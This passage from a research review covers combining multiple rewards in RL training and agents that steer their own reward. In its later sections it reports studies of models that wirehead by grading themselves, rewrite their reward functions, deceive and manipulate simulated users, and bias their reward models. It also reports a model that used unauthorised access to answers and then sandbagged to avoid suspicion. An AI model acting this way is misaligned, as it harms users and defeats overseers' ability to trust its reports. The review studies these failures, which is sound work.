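The trade-off didn't appear in every experiment. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 and left format and length almost unchanged. In a question-answering task with rewards for correctness and citations, adaptive weights raised both scores. A model trained on that task with equal weights had cited a document naming the right person, Rob Davies, but its answer described a government department and didn't name him. On open-ended writing, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise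 together, the overall score improved only from 78.9 to 79.5.

### A search agent that looked busy

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives a practitioner's account of a similar failure. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts: a score for how much the answer overlapped with the correct one, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid commands.

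By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The model was earning points for using what it retrieved and searching sparingly, while its answers got worse. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed. Verma suspected that responses were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

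Verma's solution was to multiply the four conduct terms by a gate that depends on the answer score F, which runs from 0 to 1:

reward = F + F × σ(F) × (conduct terms), where σ(F) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−F))

If the conduct terms add up to 0.5, a completely wrong answer gets 0 instead of the 0.5 a plain sum would give it. An answer with F = 0.5 gets about 0.66, and a perfect one gets 1.37. Unlike a yes-or-no gate, this gate rises gradually with correctness, so a partly correct answer still earns something for good conduct. The gate also removes the penalties from a completely wrong answer, so the answer scores no lower if the model wasted twenty searches on it.

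Verma warns that the gate doesn't help if the model almost never gets an answer right, because the conduct terms then have no effect. A model rewarded only for its answers, with no conduct terms, began to search needlessly, and its training collapsed at around step 600. Verma also tried four versions of a method that standardises each reward separately, and none beat the gated reward. He thinks this was because the rewards were correlated and scaling them equally weakened the signal for correctness.

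This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment. In a separate comparison, a run with the plain sum did not collapse but did worse than the gated one, so the sum may not explain the whole collapse. Verma estimates that showing a 5-point difference between two methods takes about 16 runs of each. He also reports that one version of the agent scored 30.8% in one evaluation and about 23.1% in another, a larger gap than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The account is most useful as a sign that the problem can arise with rewards chosen for a real task.

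### From small models to larger systems

Synthetic rewards make the failure easy to measure because the experimenters know the intended goal and how each shortcut works. However, experiments with these rewards don't show how common such shortcuts are. Few developers would reward negative answers on purpose, and Li and colleagues set a brevity limit of 200 tokens, below the 310 that a model trained for correctness used on the same problems. The clinical rubric study found a similar loss with ordinary medical criteria, so the problem isn't confined to artificial rewards.

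Larger models may take longer to shift towards the easy reward. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. At the start, 54% of its attempts were correct. After training with the brevity reward, 58% were correct under the equal average, 66% under gating and 71% under correctness alone. In the negative-answer setting, the model trained on the average did about as well as the one trained on correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 4%. Good results halfway through training are therefore weak evidence that a combination of rewards is safe.

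Equal weights can also work well at a much larger scale, as they did for accuracy and format in DeepSeek-R1. Those two rewards were highly compatible, since a response can easily be both correct and well formatted. But compatibility alone is not enough, because Yuan and colleagues' small model got stuck even though its rewards were compatible too.

GRPO's arithmetic doesn't depend on model size, so a small auxiliary weight still gives no protection in groups without a correct response. A stronger model will produce fewer such groups on the same problems, but developers often move on to harder problems as models improve. Experiments on small models also can't establish which shortcuts a more capable model would find. The shortcuts in these experiments were simple enough for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to discover within 500 steps.

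## Whether weights should change, and whether the agent can steer them

Developers sometimes raise the weight of a lagging reward during training, but a trained agent may also have reason to change its weights as it acts. If it serves people with different beliefs, changing the weights can leave them all better off by their own estimates. If its objectives discount the future at different rates, its weights must change for it to stay consistent. But once the weights depend on what the agent observes, it may gain by controlling what it observes.

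### Settling a bet between two owners

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when people disagree about those probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

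If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 the robot splits it, and above 2/3 Alice gets it all. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two divisions tie, so the robot could choose between them by colour, but then one owner expects at most 20.

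A Pareto-optimal robot instead updates the weights after each observation:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability that the person's beliefs gave to the observations

If the weights start equal, a red cake changes their ratio to 9 to 1. Alice's weight is now 0.9, so she gets the cake. If each owner were only 60% sure, the winner's weight would rise to just 0.6 and the robot would split the cake. Splitting is better here because the bet would be worth only 18 to each owner.

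The effect builds up over time. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and both owners think each day's colour is independent of the other days' colours. After two red cakes the ratio is 81 to 1. Alice then gets the third cake even if it is green, because a green cake only brings the ratio back to 9 to 1.

As with shared beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities, but here each owner's term uses that owner's beliefs. This sum is also the expected utility of an agent facing a hidden coin flip. On heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. On tails, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. A red cake is evidence for heads, and Bayes's rule gives the new weights. The coin is a mathematical fiction, so a red cake doesn't show that Alice deserves more cake. If the owners share beliefs, no observation favours either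 side and the weights stay fixed.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the arrangement to a $100 bet on the year Michael Jackson was born. The answer affects nobody's plans, but it matters to the people betting. They assume both owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise, Alice might learn that Bob has visited the bakery, and she should then revise her estimate instead of betting.

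The bet also looks good only because the owners disagree about the chance of a red cake. Whatever the real chance, their expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 if they split the cake. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that such bargains give poor results when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and suggests trying to unify their probabilities first. This seems right when the robot can share what it knows. If the owners still disagree after that, both would choose shifting weights in advance.

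Like Harsanyi's theorem, this result leaves the starting weights unspecified, so a policy that ignores Bob completely is still Pareto optimal. It also gives the owners no reason to report their beliefs honestly, a problem Critch lists as unsolved.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Weights may also need to change when an agent has only one set of beliefs. Pitis gives the example of someone who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Each day of delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9, because the benefits of work come later anyway. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

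| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the calculation every day, it gets the same answer each time and plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount rates, no combined reward that depends only on the present state and action meets all three of these conditions: the agent's combined preferences satisfy expected utility theory, the agent is indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective, and it never changes its mind about a plan merely because time has passed.

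To see why, take two policies that are ranked equally on work but not on play. The combined preference between them depends only on play, so it must discount at play's rate. By the same argument, for two policies ranked equally on play but not on work, it must discount at work's rate. Both can hold only if the two rates are equal.

The agent can escape by remembering one number for each objective. It starts each number at 1, multiplies it by the objective's discount factor at every step, and uses the result to adjust the objective's weight. In the example, the discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the agent works, and it keeps working from then on. If the discount factors never change, the agent can calculate the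 weights from the number of steps that have passed. If they depend on what the agent does, it has to store the running products, but not its whole history.

This makes the agent consistent by letting the first day's preferences control all later ones. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of its original weight relative to work. That may suit a person trying to stop procrastinating, but it is harder to defend if an agent serves several generations and the first sets the weights for the rest.

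Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which mixes some of the current generation's weights back in at every step. This gives up a little consistency so that later preferences count. In one test, the agent's taste gradually changed from playing every day to playing once every ten days. With no memory, it played for the first five days, and its plan was worth 2.635 by its own first-day standards. With a memory setting of 0.9, it played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day, for a value of 3.105. Full memory gave 3.200, but the agent never played again.

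### When the agent can choose the answer

A clock is hard to manipulate, but many agents would set their weights by asking people or watching what they do. Suppose an agent has two candidate utility functions, each with a 50% chance of being correct. The best it can achieve is 10 if the first is correct and 4 if the second is. An honest inquiry that settles the question is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

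If the agent scores itself by whichever function it ends up with, a rigged inquiry that always returns the first function is worth 10. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3 points to rig the inquiry, for example by asking only people who favour the first function or by wording the question so that people choose it.

Rescaling both functions so that their best values are 1 removes this gain, because an honest inquiry and a rigged one are now both worth 1. But rescaling equalises only the best values. Suppose honest evidence would leave the agent only 80% sure of its goal, and every plan that is good on one function is worthless on the other. The agent then expects 0.8 from its best plan. If it could toss a coin and treat the result as the final answer, it would be certain of its goal and expect 1. A fair coin favours neither function, but the agent would be replacing evidence with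 noise. It would also prefer a quick rigged answer to a slow honest one if the delay reduces its reward.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties that a learning process should have. It describes this process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability, based on everything the agent has done and observed.

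- Unriggable: The probability-weighted average of the reward functions that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.
- Uninfluenceable: Facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, and the agent's observations serve only as evidence about those facts.

In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The type of learning depends on what the child knows about the parents.

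| What the child expects | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of banker and doctor | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently has an equal chance of saying either | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

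Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row shows that some unriggable processes can be influenced. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the answer of whichever parent the agent asks becomes the correct one, though no fact about the world could make both answers right.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can build an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour by using a larger set of possible environments. But the new process may use reward functions that nobody proposed. For instance, when both parents say banker, it uses 1.5 times the banker's function minus half the doctor's.

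An unriggable agent can still do the opposite of what its designers want. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function keeps its 50% chance and its range of 0 to 1, so neither the test for rigging nor rescaling detects a problem. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

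Riggable learning can even lead the agent to choose an option that is worse on every function. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father earns only 1. But asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker function (10 against 9) and the doctor function (1 against 0). An agent that kept the two functions separate and required unanimity would never make this choice.

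The shifting weights in the cake example pass the stricter test. They depend on evidence about a coin that, in the model, landed before the robot acted, so the robot can learn about the result but can't change it.

### Asking what would have happened

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the message itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written had they never turned it on, its own message is useless because it gives no information about what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

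They tested this in a small grid world, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The standard agent used whichever answer it got first, or an even mixture of the two reward functions if it asked neither parent.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent did | Reward it expected | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
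|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it already knew, because its reward function would change only once it heard the answer. In the second, it avoided both parents because it knew their answer would be unfavorable.

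The counterfactual method works here because the agent knows how the parents behave and because the designers chose the right default. Outside a grid world, the agent has to estimate what people would have said in a situation that never happened, and someone has to define what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. Designers therefore have to choose between settling a great deal in advance and keeping the ability to correct the agent later, which most will want.

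### When people's preferences really change

The counterfactual method is meant to find an answer the agent can't affect, but an agent may also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates every further step at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

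Using only Bob's initial preferences prevents this but creates other problems. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

The closest match to the counterfactual remedy is to judge each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This can still make the person worse off. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it on his own and would hate the life if he did. Left alone, he keeps the ambition, so a system that serves it pushes him into poetry and makes him miserable. The system still has a reason to change Derek, even though it can't change the standard it is judged by. The method also gives no credit for helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is part of a tutor's or therapist's job.

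Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too restrictive to be useful. One of the restrictive objectives allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. This is the unanimity rule applied to one person's possible selves, and it has the same problem of blocking action. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and its harms come later.

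### Models that influence their own reward

An agent can steer its reward most directly by setting the reward itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama's grades for its summaries rose to about 0.95, while their measured quality was about 0.05. A version trained on an outside score reached a quality of about 0.20. When Llama graded itself but the grade didn't affect the reward, the gap between grade and quality fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward thus removed much of the inflation, but the model was still overconfident.

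A model can be expected to give itself high marks when those marks are its reward. The experiment is more useful for showing how quickly this can replace doing the task, since each run had only 500 rounds. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a much simpler agent, which acted in a grid world and had a built-in extra reward. When given a free reset action, the agent used it dozens of times per episode, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4.

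Models can also find such a route without direct training on it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks, each easier to game than the last. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions in new settings. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behavior. The review describes the training as artificial and leaves open how often the behavior would arise naturally.

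When the reward comes from people, a model can increase it by manipulating them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded and, in therapy-style chats, to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to pick them out and behaved well with the rest, so an average over all users would hide most of the harm. Other language models played the users, so the results don't show how often real people would give such ratings.

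A model can also bias its reward without deceiving anyone. Labelers usually compare responses that the model itself produced. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose better answers tended to mention "AI". When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, usually preferred the one without the word. But it chose the better answers, so the reward model learned to favour the word too. Further training raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to 100%. The same method amplified brand promotion and statements about self-preservation when the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses. The researchers built in the link between quality and bias deliberately, and the effect disappeared when they removed it. The experiment shows that a model's outputs can steer what its reward model learns, but not that models form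 such links by themselves.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model's choices depend on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others said the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

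These models couldn't change what the grader rewarded, so the test doesn't measure steering. But a model that follows the grader against its developers' wishes has a reason to influence the grader if it can. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
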